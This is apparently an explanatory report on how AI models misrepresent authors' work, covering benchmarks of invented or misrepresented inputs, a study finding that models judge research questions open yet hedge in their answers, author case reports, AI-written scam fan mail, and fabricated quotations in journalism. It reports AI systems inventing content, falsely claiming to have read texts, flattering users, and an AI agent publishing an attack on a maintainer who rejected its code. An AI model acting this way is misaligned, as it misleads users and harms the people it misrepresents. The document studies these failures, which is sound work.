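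Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a broader measure. In about 4,100 simulated sessions, an investigator model played the user and set up files and tools, and a judge model scored the transcripts. The "input hallucination" score covers invented or seriously misrepresented content from files, tool outputs and earlier messages, whether or not the model had the source. Mythos 5.1 scored significantly lower on this than earlier Claude models. Anthropic considers the scores useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute size depends on the mix of scenarios, and the judge was itself a Claude model.

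Factual errors can increase from one model to the next even as situational errors decrease. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented its inputs less than Mythos 5 did, but on factual questions without a search tool, it abstained less often and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. An author could find such a model more likely to point out a missing attachment, but also more likely to guess at a paper's findings from memory.

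### Things that do not exist

A question about a source tests the model's memory when the source isn't attached. Most training data is secret, so outsiders can't tell whether a model had a chance to learn the answer. *PhantomBench* avoids this problem by asking about 62,411 invented terms and names.

The researchers invented names by combining pieces of real ones. For example, they merged "enteric" with "macromolecule" and substituted the result for "nuclear" in "nuclear chemistry" to get "entermolecule chemistry". They also recombined the names of real conferences to get "Methods in Intelligent Human". They kept only inventions with no match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. Any information a model provides about these inventions is false, so the researchers define the hallucination rate as the share of answers that do not abstain. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified each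 answer as abstaining or not.

Six small open models answered questions about the whole collection. They hallucinated in 16.2% of answers about whether something existed and 33.4% of answers about what it meant. The models' average rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

Larger commercial models had the same weakness. On a subset of about a thousand invented terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash wrongly accepted 6.3% when asked whether they existed, but explained the meaning of 41.6%. The older Gemini 3.5 Flash explained slightly fewer, 37.0%. The study did not test any Claude models or Gemini 4, which Google has since released.

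The wording of the question therefore matters a great deal. "What did Ilves's 2021 follow-up find?" assumes that a follow-up exists, while "Did Ilves publish a follow-up in 2021?" leaves that open for the model to check. Anthropic tests for this too, by asking about each false premise once directly and once in a way that assumes it is true. A model gets credit only if it rejects the premise both times. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, ahead of the more capable Mythos 5.

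Specialised training does not always make models more cautious either. *PhantomBench* compared models tuned for medicine and law with the general models they came from. On invented medical terms, the hallucination rate fell from 90% to 47% in a medical version of Gemma, but rose from 67% to 76% in a medical version of Mistral. In a legal version, the rate on invented legal terms rose from 64% to 90%.

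The researchers read 64 answers that had counted as abstentions and found false information about related things in 17% of them. In one, a model correctly responded that it had no information about a "Delta Air train crash", but then described a Delta plane supposedly grounded by a train derailment in 2017. The equivalent for Ilves would be a reply that correctly denies there is a 2021 follow-up but then summarizes the 2019 paper inaccurately.

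The test matters to authors because the models responded to invented concepts, such as "entermolecule chemistry", much as they responded to rare real ones. The researchers repeated their questions with rare concepts, which had at most 15 matches in the document collection, and common ones, which had at least 500. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and category. The rates for invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare concepts, but only 0.31 with those for common ones.

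The models also abstained in similar ways when asked about invented and rare concepts. The researchers sorted abstentions into five types, such as expressing uncertainty, asking for context or suggesting the user had made a typo. They compared the mix of types between groups of concepts, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The median difference was 0.09 between invented and rare concepts, and over 0.4 between either of those and common ones.

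The models that abstained most on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on existing ones, though the two rates were not necessarily equal. Part of this correlation probably arises because some models abstain more on everything, but it still fits the evidence from model internals that unfamiliar names trigger refusals whether or not they are real. If a model processes a paper with six citations much like one that doesn't exist, then training it to reject invented papers could also make it deny that Ilves's real paper exists.

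Web search helps with things that do not exist, because an empty result strongly suggests that they don't. *PhantomBench* warns that search may help less with things that exist but are rare. A search for Ilves's paper would probably find the title and some papers that cite it, which is enough to show that the paper exists but not to show what it found.

### Real papers credited with too much

The tests described so far involve models that had no relevant information. Zyskind (2026), in *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, studied models that had the relevant papers and could assess them correctly, but still gave users a misleading account of them.

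Zyskind took 40 research questions from highly rated papers at a 2026 conference on language models. None of the papers was public before July 2026, after the tested models had been trained, and reviewers had accepted them as new, which is good evidence that the questions had been open. Each model received a request from a researcher about to start a project, asking whether anyone had already studied the question. The model could search for earlier papers but could not find the one that answered the question. Its reply was the "normal answer".

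In a fresh session, the same model received the papers it had found and had to reply YES, someone has studied this, or NO, nobody has. Two other models, which did not know which system had written a normal answer, labelled it "studied", "hedged" or "open". To count as open, an answer had to state that the question was unstudied and describe earlier work in a way that was consistent with this. The reporting gap is the difference between two shares, in percentage points:

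gap = 100 × [share of NO judgments − share of normal answers labelled open]

GPT-6 Astra judged 39 of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but said so plainly in only three of its 40 normal answers.

| Model | Judged the question unstudied | Stated this plainly in a normal answer | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 8% | 90 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 38% | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 92% | 35% | 57 |
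| GPT-6 Luna | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98% | 68% | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 78% | 48% | 30 |

Since all 40 questions were open, a model that always replied NO would score 100% on the judgments without knowing anything. Zyskind therefore ran a second test that mixed studied and open questions. The open ones included "ladders", which start from a question that a published paper answers and then change one part of it, two parts, or the whole field. The models' judgments were right 89–99% of the time, with studied and open questions weighted equally. When a paper that answered the question was available, normal answers reported this plainly in 88–100% of cases. So the models could usually tell studied questions from open ones, and their answers were unclear mainly when nobody had done the work.

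Few normal answers claimed outright that a question had been studied. More often, they conceded that it was open but said earlier papers had done most of the research. For example, one question was whether a model can use a handful of someone's past decisions to predict what personal information they will share in a conversation. GPT-6 Sol's normal answer began "Yes—substantially, though your exact setting may still be open." The paper it cited had tested other privacy settings and used far more of each person's history.

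The answers also credited the cited researchers with results they never obtained, which would give them reason to object. Zyskind graded how much of the question each cited paper covered, from 0 for unrelated work to 4 for a complete answer, and graded the model's description of the paper on the same scale. A description graded 3 or 4 was a "near-match claim", and it was wrong if the paper itself deserved 2 or less. For the 40 conference questions, 34 of the 43 near-match claims were wrong.

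Most citations come with no near-match claim, so that figure does not mean that models exaggerate 79% of the papers they cite. On the ladder questions, three of the models described 18% to 24% of grade 2 papers as near matches. When Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, with the full text in most cases, they rejected 31 of the 34 wrong claims about the conference questions. In a larger set of ladder questions, they rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones.

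These are the same kind of error as the sentence about delayed buses in Ilves's letter. But here the model had the facts or could get them, and its normal answer left them out, so the usual explanation that it lacked the facts does not apply.

The closest earlier paper seems to cause much of the hedging. Zyskind asked the same open ladder questions with that paper and again with a less relevant paper on the same topic, changing nothing else. The share of hedged answers fell from 61% to 33%, although the models judged nearly all the questions to be open both times. Astra's share fell from 70% to 18%, while the shares for the three Claude models barely changed.

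Memory may account for part of that difference. Hedging dropped by 47 points when a model did not remember the paper Zyskind had removed, but by only 14 points when it did. Of the answers that named the missing paper, 81% were hedged, compared with 17% of the others. A user who controls which documents a model receives therefore does not fully control which documents shape the answer.

### Why the gap grows with capability

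To compare a wider range of models, Zyskind gave 22 of them the same questions and papers, with no search. The correlation between general capability, as measured by a public index, and the reporting gap was 0.81. This is partly because the gap is calculated by subtracting plain statements from correct judgments, so it widens when judgments improve and the answers stay the same. Some older models wrongly judged that open questions had been studied, which gave them small or even negative gaps.

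More capable models were better at recognising an open question, but their answers were less likely to state plainly that it was open. On the conference questions, the share of answers that did so fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.75.

More capable models remember more of the papers behind the ladder questions, which may give them more related work to bring up. This does not fully explain the correlation between capability and the gap, which was still 0.78 after Zyskind accounted for it. The study does not establish what else is responsible. The correlation was weaker among the 16 current models, at 0.59, so the difference between old and new models contributes to the overall figure.

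### Rebuilding the answer

Zyskind's remedy uses a fixed template, instead of the model, to write the final answer. The model first gives the separate YES or NO judgment, then separately checks how much of the question each cited paper covers. The template puts the judgment at the top, followed by what the closest paper leaves unanswered and a list of the other papers as related work. The share of plainly open answers rose from 8% to 95% with Astra's original search results, and from 52% to 92% when all six systems had the same papers.

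Much of this improvement follows from the design, since an answer that opens with the model's judgment will usually convey that judgment. The remedy also preserves the model's mistakes. When Fable 5.1 had the shared papers, it judged only 82% of the questions to be open, and 82% of its rebuilt answers reported the question as open.

In one of Zyskind's variations, asking a model to begin with its judgment raised the share of open answers only from 52% to 63%, because the descriptions of earlier papers that followed still made the question sound partly answered. For Astra, checking full texts instead of abstracts raised the share from 62% to 92%. Anyone who wants an accurate account of what a paper covers is therefore better off supplying the whole paper.

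On 30 open questions from the second test, Astra plainly said the question was open in 3% of its answers to the original requests. That rose to 80% when the request was instead to list the published studies that had addressed the question and report what they found. "Is this research question novel?" produced the widest gaps of all the wordings, 98 points for Astra and 82 for Sonnet 5.5.

The remedy's effect on the person who reads the answer is less clear. Zyskind asked other models, standing in for researchers, whether to pursue each project. They advised explaining how the project differed from earlier work 84% of the time after an answer that did not plainly call the question open, and 23% of the time after one that did. Rebuilding the answers lowered the overall rate of this advice from 52% to 49% for one pair of simulated readers and from 70% to 39% for another. No human researchers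 took part, models also did the labelling and grading, and most of the questions were about machine learning.

Zyskind gave the six systems research ideas from old conference submissions, along with the original submission deadline, and asked whether anyone had already studied them. In their normal answers, the systems called 58% of the ideas that reviewers had rated most novel "studied", but only 28% of the least novel ones, probably because the models remembered the submissions themselves, which had since become part of the literature. A separate check, which can also pick up other papers, flagged possible recognition for 72% of the most novel ideas and 33% of the least novel. A chatbot could therefore tell researchers who describe their own published idea that somebody else had already studied it.

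### Does it matter who is asking?

The users in these experiments are anonymous or are imaginary researchers planning a project. A model might respond differently to an author who asks about their own paper. The user might mention being the author, and the model may be able to infer it even if they don't.

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave models a single text and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, list of candidates or writing samples to compare. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public. It named one of the authors for 46% of preprints that appeared after its training cutoff. When it put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the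 time.

Success at identifying an author depended on how much of their writing the model had probably seen. Desai and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the writers' names and asked how familiar it was with each. It later correctly attributed 92% of stories by people it had rated as well known, but under 2% of texts by people it had rated as unknown. A model would probably not identify Ilves, who has one paper, but it might identify a prolific researcher who pastes in a draft and calls it a colleague's.

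A model's rating of its own familiarity might also warn users that it is likely to get a person's work wrong. But Desai and colleagues tested whether models could name the author of a text, whereas an author asking about their work needs the model to describe a text's contents given only a name or title. They also did not test whether recognising an author changes what a model says about the work.

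None of the experiments described here tests whether a model's accuracy changes when the user says "I wrote this." That claim could lead the model to give more praise and guess more confidently, or to ask for the text more often. Anthropic's simulated sessions already produce separate scores for excessive praise and for misrepresented files, so researchers could measure how the claim affects each.

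In a suitable experiment, researchers would each contribute one widely cited paper and one obscure one, and the experimenters would add a plausible title for a paper the researcher never wrote. In a fresh session each time, they would ask the model for the paper's main finding and its limitations. The prompts would differ only in whether they included "I wrote this paper", "A colleague wrote this paper", or no sentence about authorship. For each real paper, the experimenters would repeat all three versions with the full text attached, with only the title, and with a file mentioned but not attached.

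People who did not know which wording the model had received would check each claim against the paper. They would count errors and abstentions, and score praise separately, since a model could become more flattering without becoming less accurate. The authors could also rate the answers, but their ratings should not decide the result because they have a stake in it.

If a model can identify the author from the attached text, it might infer that the user is the author even without being told "I wrote this", which would complicate the comparison. The experimenters could ask the model in another session who wrote each text, then analyse recognised and unrecognised papers separately. In the versions with only a title or a missing file, the model has no text whose style it could recognise, though it could still identify the author from a well-known title.

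The experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose that 30% of answers contain an error when the user says nothing about authorship, and 35% do when the user claims to be the author. The experimenters would need about 1,400 independent answers for each wording to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. Using the same papers with every wording would reduce that number.

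The experimenters could also use Zyskind's method to distinguish failing to detect a missing file from detecting it but not reporting it. After each answer about a missing file, they would give a fresh session the same input and ask only whether the input contains the paper, YES or NO. The gap would be the share of NO replies minus the share of ordinary answers that mention the paper is missing. If "I wrote this" widened the gap while the share of NO replies stayed the same, the model would still be able to detect the missing file but would be less likely to tell the author.

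## Case reports from authors who caught it

Some authors have run a rough version of this experiment by accident. They asked a chatbot about their own writing, opened a letter that praised it, or read an article that quoted it, and found something attributed to them that they had never written. Their accounts are much messier than controlled tests, because the author often has to guess what text the model had access to, and sometimes whether a model was involved at all. But they record how a particular person noticed the error and what happened next, which the tests leave out.

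### Asking a chatbot about one's own essays

In 2025, Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose which of her essays to link in a query letter, the short pitch that writers send to literary agents. After some exchanges, she began to wonder whether ChatGPT was reading the essays at all. It had quoted lines she did not write and had apparently opened links that did not work. She published the conversation as unedited screenshots.

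The broken links are better evidence that it had not read them than the invented lines are. A model can make things up about a document it has, as Claude Fable 5 did in the working session described earlier. But it could not have read them through links that don't work, though it might have reached them another way.

Guinzburg wanted a recommendation, and it is hard to tell from a recommendation whether the model has read the work. "Send the agent the second essay" isn't false even if the model hasn't read that essay. If ChatGPT had given its advice without quoting anything, she might have followed it and never found out that it hadn't read her essays.

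*When The Oracle Lies*, the account with the invented brother, began as an attempt to repeat someone else's experience. The newsletter writer had read a post about an author who gave their work to ChatGPT, got one falsehood after another, and called it their "Black Mirror moment", after the television series about technology going wrong. The writer couldn't find the post again, but it was probably by Guinzburg, who makes the same comparison.

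This second conversation is easier to interpret, because the writer kept asking about the same essay while changing the information ChatGPT had. The essay, "Overdrawn at the Memory Bank", was about the excitement of building an app with an AI tool and the empty feeling afterwards.

The first answer opened with a claim to have pulled the article from Substack, which hosts the newsletter. It praised the writer's supposed analysis of a 1984 television film with the same title, listed areas to improve, and linked to the film on YouTube. Its source labels included Wikipedia and YouTube as well as the newsletter's own site, as one would expect if a web search for the title had found the film instead of the essay.

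The second answer also needed little more than the title. With the film ruled out, ChatGPT still had the words "overdrawn", "memory" and "bank", and it produced an essay about a person who felt emotionally overdrawn, like an emptied bank account. The brother has no apparent source.

ChatGPT's third answer described the essay roughly correctly. By then the writer had supplied the text and scolded ChatGPT twice. The scolding seems unlikely to explain the improvement, since after the first one ChatGPT invented something even stranger.

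ChatGPT also said it had assumed the subject from the title alone. This is probably right, but the admission is poor evidence for it, because the writer had just asked whether ChatGPT had read the piece or guessed from the title and their past chats. ChatGPT repeated the part about the title, then falsely claimed in the same reply to have read the real essay. A chatbot's confession, like the one Richard Murphy published, is also generated text and needs the same checking.

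Two readers commented that the same thing had happened to them. One had pasted in a link to a published newsletter whose title was a pun. ChatGPT took the pun literally, apologised when challenged, and then made up something else from the same title. This reader now pastes in the whole text, which has evidently stopped the invention. They find the feedback slightly helpful, but can't get ChatGPT to stop calling them a genius.

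### Praise from strangers

The letter to Ilves about buses was unsolicited, as are most such letters. Greene, a science-fiction novelist, reports receiving more than fifty marketing pitches in 33 days in *I Set a Trap for a Book-Marketing Scammer* (2025). The running tally in the same post is lower, with seven by the end of October and twenty-three more in the first three weeks of November. Entangled Text's *Novelist traces AI-written fake fan mail to a scam compound* (2026) summarises a Guardian article in which a novelist describes receiving AI-written fan mail almost every day. A writer mentioned in The Common Reader's *AI Targets Writers and Editors* gets three to five such messages a month, and the number is rising.

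These counts of letters can't be read as counts of fabricated engagement, because some of the letters barely mention a book. Greene's included a price list for paid reviews and an offer of TikTok features.

An author usually has to infer from an email's wording that nobody read the book, but one sender made this obvious by forgetting to fill in the blanks. Strauss (2026) reproduces the email in *How Those Personalized Generative AI Scam Emails Are Built*, written for Writer Beware, a blog that covers publishing scams and is sponsored by the Science Fiction and Fantasy Writers Association. The email, dated 22 September 2026, came from someone posing as a HarperCollins editor. It named a book and expressed strong admiration for it, but had bracketed placeholders where the book's theme, best feature and genre should have been. The sender had also run the editor's name and the publisher's together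 into one word.

According to Strauss, the details that normally fill those blanks come from the author's website, shop listings and reviews, and the chatbots mostly get them right. An author who looks for mistakes to spot such letters may therefore miss others that are just as empty. Strauss lists the usual mistakes as another person's name, a wrong or nonexistent title, and invented details of the author's life.

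Some recipients noticed that the praise would have suited almost any book. The children's author Jonathan Emmett received a message about "Sky Boy" through his website's contact page. Emmett explains in *AUTHORS BEWARE! If you receive a flattering email about your book* that the book is called *Skyboy* and that nothing in the rest of the message was specific to it. The sender also asked whether it was his first children's book. The first pitch Greene received complimented his blurb and keywords, which a stranger can see without opening the book.

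In Literary Hub's *The Latest Literary Scam* (2026), Adam Hochschild describes receiving a letter of praise for *Homage to Catalonia*, George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. The letter described the book well enough but was addressed to Orwell, who died in 1950. Hochschild wrote the foreword to a new edition about ten years ago. He supposes that the AI looked for Orwell's email address, found none, and used that of the other person named on the cover.

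Hochschild also thinks the AI had clearly read the book. It may have, in the sense that such a famous text probably left a strong trace in the model's parameters, but it could equally have drawn on decades of reviews and study guides. For a book this well known, accurate praise is very weak evidence that anyone read it to write the letter. The error that exposed the letter had nothing to do with the book's contents.

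Authors can also catch these letters by comparing them. Abrahams (2026), who founded the Ig Nobel Prizes for odd research, posted a note of admiration from a far more famous author and said it was about the sixth, each from a different author and all with nearly identical wording. Any one of them alone might have passed as a kind gesture. Strauss has seen enough of these letters to recognise stock phrases, such as "recently had the opportunity" in an opening about looking at a book, and "Warm regards" at the end. Plenty of sincere people write like this too, so the phrases are a reason to look more closely but only weak evidence of whether the sender read anything.

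### Who is the letter from?

Many recipients didn't need to judge the praise because they could check the sender. Virginia Postrel, who writes nonfiction, constantly gets emails in the names of real novelists who work in genres she doesn't read. In *A Plague of Mysterious, AI-Written Emails from "Fellow Authors"*, she gives the example of an email under the name of E. K. Johnston, a Canadian writer of young-adult fiction. The sender's address left out the "t" in Johnston.

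Letters like these misrepresent two authors. The recipient gets praise from someone who probably hasn't read the book, and the supposed sender gets credit for a letter they never wrote. Neal Stephenson, whose warning Postrel quotes, objected to the fraud and just as much to the prose, which he called "AI slop that I wouldn't be caught dead writing".

The author Jason Sanford played along with a book-club offer to investigate it. According to InsideHook's *AI Scammers Are Now Using Book Clubs to Target Authors*, he was asked to make a bank transfer to an account in a different person's name. When Sanford said he suspected a scam, his contact offered to put him in touch with well-known authors who could vouch for the service. One of the addresses supposedly belonged to Elena Ferrante, the Italian novelist who has kept her identity secret for decades. Sanford checked with her publisher, Europa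 Editions, to confirm that the address was not hers.

Authors can often check an invitation quickly by asking the real organisation. The essayist in The Common Reader was invited to a literary festival in Wales, with travel and accommodation paid, and learned the invitation was fake by sending one email to the festival's board. A web search is less dependable. A basic search is enough to expose some of the fake reading communities that approach authors, but the book club that wrote to Kate Greathead had an active page with more than a thousand members and a record of monthly events, according to Air Mail. Such a page could itself be faked, and even if the club is real, the person writing may not belong to it.

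Verifying the sender also doesn't show whether anyone read the book. A real editor could ask a chatbot for two admiring sentences about a book that nobody in the office has opened, and send them from a genuine address. All the cases here involve fraud or suspected fraud, so the recipients had more to check than the praise itself.

Flattery may be becoming less useful as a clue. Writer Beware's *Production Companies, Literary Agents, Foreign Languages* reports that newer emails, which impersonate editors and literary agents, tend to be less flowery. A false agent asks for the author's manuscript, waits only a few days, and then refers the author to an "editor", played by the same scammer, who will repair it for a large fee. Because the scammer has the full text, the author can't expose the scam by showing that the "agent" never had the manuscript. The best clue is the quick reply, since few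 agents read and judge an unsolicited manuscript within days.

### When the author believes the letter

Most of these authors lost only time, but John Cocks also lost $478. Klawans (2026), in *Authors are being bombarded by literary scammers*, retells his case from The Guardian. A correspondent called Mary Brown promised to help distribute Cocks's book to a wide network of book clubs, and he paid for a video trailer and some commissioned reviews. He became suspicious only after paying, when he noticed someone else's name on the PayPal receipt.

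The request for money often comes late. In a second email that Strauss reproduces, from May 2026, the sender had pasted in the chatbot's planning notes along with its draft reply. Several messages into the exchange, the notes rated the author as warm and cooperative and discussed why it was too early to send a payment link. Authors who forward such letters to Strauss are often confused because the first ones don't mention a fee, and some presumably take that as a sign of good faith.

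In Literary Hub, Hochschild gives a plausible reason why the letters work on people who know their own books better than anyone. The praise is most tempting when it concerns an earlier book that reviewers neglected, because someone seems to have finally seen its qualities. He assumes that most writers fell for the first letter, or nearly did. If he is right, Ilves is an easy target, because a paper with six citations has had few admirers and its author has a reason to overlook a slightly wrong description of the results.

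It isn't clear who sends the letters. The novelist in the Guardian article traced one book-club offer to the Philippines and connected it with industrial scam operations, according to Entangled Text, a company that sells AI writing tools. Snigdha Poonam, reporting for The Dial, found that payments often led to third parties in Nigeria with American bank accounts, as Klawans notes. Several unrelated groups may well be using the same cheap tools.

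The novelist also complained that the AI systems behind the letters had learned from authors' own books, and cited Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with writers. That complaint is about copying and doesn't explain the letters, since a model can train on a novel and retain almost nothing specific about it. If the letters drew on the text of the books, they would presumably contain more than the material on the back cover.

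### Invented quotations in a news story

An invented quotation in a news story can mislead many more people than a letter to one person, and the person quoted may be among the last to see it. Shambaugh found one attributed to him while catching up on coverage of a different problem with AI.

Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs. In February 2026 he turned down a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun, which he took to be an AI agent, meaning a model that can act online by itself. The account then published an attack on him for "gatekeeping". An Ars Technica article about this attributed several quotations to Shambaugh's blog, none of which he had written. Nobody from Ars Technica had contacted him.

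The invented quotations were plausible. One warned that agents could research people and publish personalised stories about them on a large scale, and that even inaccurate stories could become part of a lasting public record. Another was about the blurring line between human intentions and machine output. 404 Media, in *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, reported that it could not find this one in the blog. Shambaugh might have agreed with both. In his response he complained that a false account of him was now in the "persistent public record", which is very close to the first invented quotation and may be a deliberate echo of it. A reader who knew his opinions would have had no reason to suspect that the quoted words were not his.

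Even a reader who checked the blog could not be completely sure that the quotations had never appeared there. Blogs change after publication, and one commenter on Shambaugh's post reasonably wondered whether the quotations came from an earlier version. Shambaugh could rule this out from memory, but anyone else would need an archived copy.

He guessed that the reporters had asked ChatGPT or something similar to collect quotations, or perhaps to write the whole article. His blog blocks AI agents from copying its pages, and he reasoned that if the tool couldn't open the page, it would have produced plausible quotations instead. He had tried to turn the block off the previous day but couldn't work out how.

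Benj Edwards, the co-author responsible, gave a different account. He said that he had been ill and in a hurry, and had accidentally used ChatGPT's paraphrase of the blog instead of Shambaugh's own words. He also said that people had written the text of the article itself. 404 Media's report of his statement does not mention a blocked page.

In Edwards's account, ChatGPT paraphrased the post, so it presumably had the text, and the error arose only when a journalist put the paraphrase in quotation marks. In Shambaugh's version, ChatGPT didn't have the post and made up its contents, which would be fabricated engagement. Edwards's account deserves more weight because he was in a position to know what he had given ChatGPT, while Shambaugh was guessing from outside, though Edwards also had his own conduct to explain. His account doesn't quite rule out Shambaugh's, since a model that can't open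 a page may still return something that looks like a paraphrase of it, and a hurried reader might not notice. The conversation log would settle the question.

A model that reliably reported when it could not open a page would have helped prevent the error in Shambaugh's version of events, but not in Edwards's. Searching the blog for each quotation before publication would have worked in either.

Ars Technica took the article down later the same day. For a while the link led only to an error page, with neither the false quotations nor any explanation of what was wrong with them. The editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, then published the editor's note, in which he wrote that the episode appeared isolated after a review of recent work and that the site had apologised to Shambaugh. TheWrap later reported that Ars Technica had fired a reporter over the false quotations. The correction was unusually fast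 and complete, helped by the attention Shambaugh was already getting from journalists that week, and an academic with little public presence would have to work harder to get one.

MJ Rathbun's post, the attack that started all this, is a less clear case of misrepresentation. It claimed that Shambaugh had closed the request because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome as contributors. Shambaugh replied that the project requires a human to be involved in new code, and that he had set this task aside for beginners to learn from. The post attributed a hostile motive to a real decision, so it is closer to a disputed interpretation than to an invented quotation. 404 Media also pointed out that nobody could tell from the available information whether the post was written by an AI or by a person pretending to be one.

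The agent's post still persuaded people. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, generally where the discussion linked to the agent's post and not to his own. This is the impression of someone with good reason to be annoyed, but it is consistent with how readers tend to believe an account of an event when it is the only one they have.

Books can contain the same error. In a May roundup of publishing news, Bransford (2026) pointed to a New York Times report by Benjamin Mullin about a book on truth in the age of AI that included quotations an AI had made up. The people quoted are in a worse position than Shambaugh was, because a website can quickly delete an article but a publisher can't change copies already sold.

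Scholars credited with nonexistent papers have a similar difficulty. Ben Williamson, an Edinburgh researcher, found the same false citation in several papers, so a correction in one would not have removed it from the others. Later authors or models may also repeat any citation left uncorrected.

### Cases that nobody reports

A case report exists only if an author saw the text, recognised the error and decided to tell people about it, so the number of reports can't on its own show how many authors were affected. Suppose chatbots misdescribe the work of 1,000 authors, 30% of them notice, and 2% of those write about it in public. That makes six reports. There would also be six if chatbots misdescribed the work of only 100 authors, but 60% noticed and 10% of those wrote about it.

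The errors that authors report are probably unusual ones, such as a letter to George Orwell or a brother who never lived, because these make good stories. An author is less likely to report a summary that gets an essay's emphasis slightly wrong, and may put it down to clumsy writing. Strauss's remark that the chatbots mostly get the details right suggests that many letters contain nothing an author could point to as a mistake. The people who publish these accounts also tend to have somewhere to publish them, such as a newsletter or a column, although Ilves's web page is dead.

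An author less careful than the Guardian journalist was with the unfamiliar article might also accuse a chatbot of inventing something real. To estimate how often models misrepresent an author's work, researchers need to choose a sample before they know which items are wrong, then check every item in it.

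## Surveys and audits: how often sources are misrepresented

Unlike case reports, surveys and audits can measure error rates, and in some of them the people who made the source judge the AI's text.

### Authors who received an AI review

In 2025, the organisers of AAAI-26, a major AI research conference, gave a clearly labelled AI-written review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that entered full review, alongside at least two human reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and a survey of the people who read its reviews, including the papers' authors.

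The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and always had the whole paper as both a PDF and plain text. In early tests with only the PDF, the model misread equations and tables. The model examined the paper in five stages, including correctness and significance, and then drafted a review. It compared the draft with the paper, looked for unsupported claims and revised the text.

Survey respondents rated their agreement with statements about a review on a five-point scale, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 were about AI reviews and 3,825 about human ones. Biswas and colleagues compared the two groups' average ratings.

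AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher on accurately identifying technical errors in the paper. Respondents also agreed more, by 0.22 points, that AI reviews made technical errors of their own. Biswas and colleagues report this difference as −0.22 because agreement counts against the review. The two results are compatible, since a reviewer who raises more points has more chances to be right or wrong.

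A difference of 0.22 points in the average rating shows which kind of review respondents thought was worse, but not how many reviews misrepresented a paper. It could arise if 22 in every 100 respondents rated AI reviews one step higher, say "neutral" instead of "disagree", or if five or six in every 100 chose "strongly agree" instead of "strongly disagree".

The differences between AI and human reviews were consistently larger in authors' answers than in those of reviewers and conference officials. Authors know their own methods best, but they also had reasons to judge either kind of review unfairly. The human reviewers gave scores that could get a paper rejected, while the AI review contained no score or recommendation, so authors had less reason to resent it. An author may also call a correct criticism an error. Because everyone knew which review came from the AI, opinions about AI in general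 could also have affected the ratings.

The respondents also selected themselves. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, which can cover at most 2.5% of the papers. Those who answered may have been unusually pleased or angry, in unknown proportions. Across the whole survey, 320 responses included usable written comments, and factual errors and misreadings were among the five most common complaints about the AI reviews.

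Biswas and colleagues had a more reliable way to count one kind of fabrication, invented citations. They took 100 AI reviews at random and ran all 1,356 citations in them through GPTZero, a commercial checking tool. It flagged ten, which the researchers then looked up by hand. Nine were correct, and the tenth named a real paper by the right authors but gave the wrong conference, so the check found no invented papers. The model that wrote the reviews had a web search tool for finding related work and instructions to cite only published research, which probably helped. The check covered only whether the cited works existed, not whether the reviews described them correctly.

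### Helpful feedback that is not always true

Google has offered authors a similar service before they submit. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports on trials at STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, and ICML, a machine learning conference. The tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions to the two conferences, and only the authors received its comments. It splits a paper into sections, has models examine each one with the full paper as context, and combines their reports. In the version Jayaram and colleagues describe, the last step includes a Google search to catch papers or theorems that do not exist.

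One survey question asked authors how much of the feedback was "grounded", meaning factual, which comes close to asking how often the tool made things up. At STOC, 55.8% of 124 respondents chose "mostly" or "all", as did 64.8% of 733 at ICML. Jayaram and colleagues, who mostly work at Google, call this a strong positive result, but 44.2% of STOC respondents and 35.2% of ICML respondents did not choose either answer.

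Yet over 90% in both groups called the feedback very or mostly helpful. If everyone answered both questions, at least 37% of STOC respondents found the feedback helpful without rating it mostly grounded. This can happen because an author can dismiss a false comment fairly quickly, and a true comment may save the paper. One author had to add seven or eight pages after the tool found a simple bug that the authors had missed for months. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor guide to how often a model misdescribes someone's work.

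The authors complained most often about mistakes about dates, badly parsed PDFs and false claims that a proof or argument was wrong. Jayaram and colleagues say they have dealt with the first two through better search and parsing. False claims about proofs are harder to prevent, because the model can have every line of a proof and still reason about it badly. Such errors are closer to misreading than to fabricated engagement, so the 44% at STOC is not a fabrication rate.

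The survey also asked for one verdict on a whole set of comments, so feedback rated "mostly grounded" could still include several false statements about the paper. The 857 respondents account for fewer than one in five submissions, and both trials used a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that is now old.

### Broadcasters check their own reporting

Journalists have run the closest thing to a large audit of invented quotations, starting with the BBC. BBC journalists who were experts in each question's topic graded answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. According to Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, 13% of the quotations credited to BBC articles differed from the original or did not appear in the cited article. Of the answers that cited the BBC, 19% contained factual errors.

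A second round followed with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, which published the results in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the four assistants in 14 languages. Their journalists then graded 2,709 answers. The graders had not necessarily written the stories, but they knew their outlet's work and could compare an answer with the article it cited.

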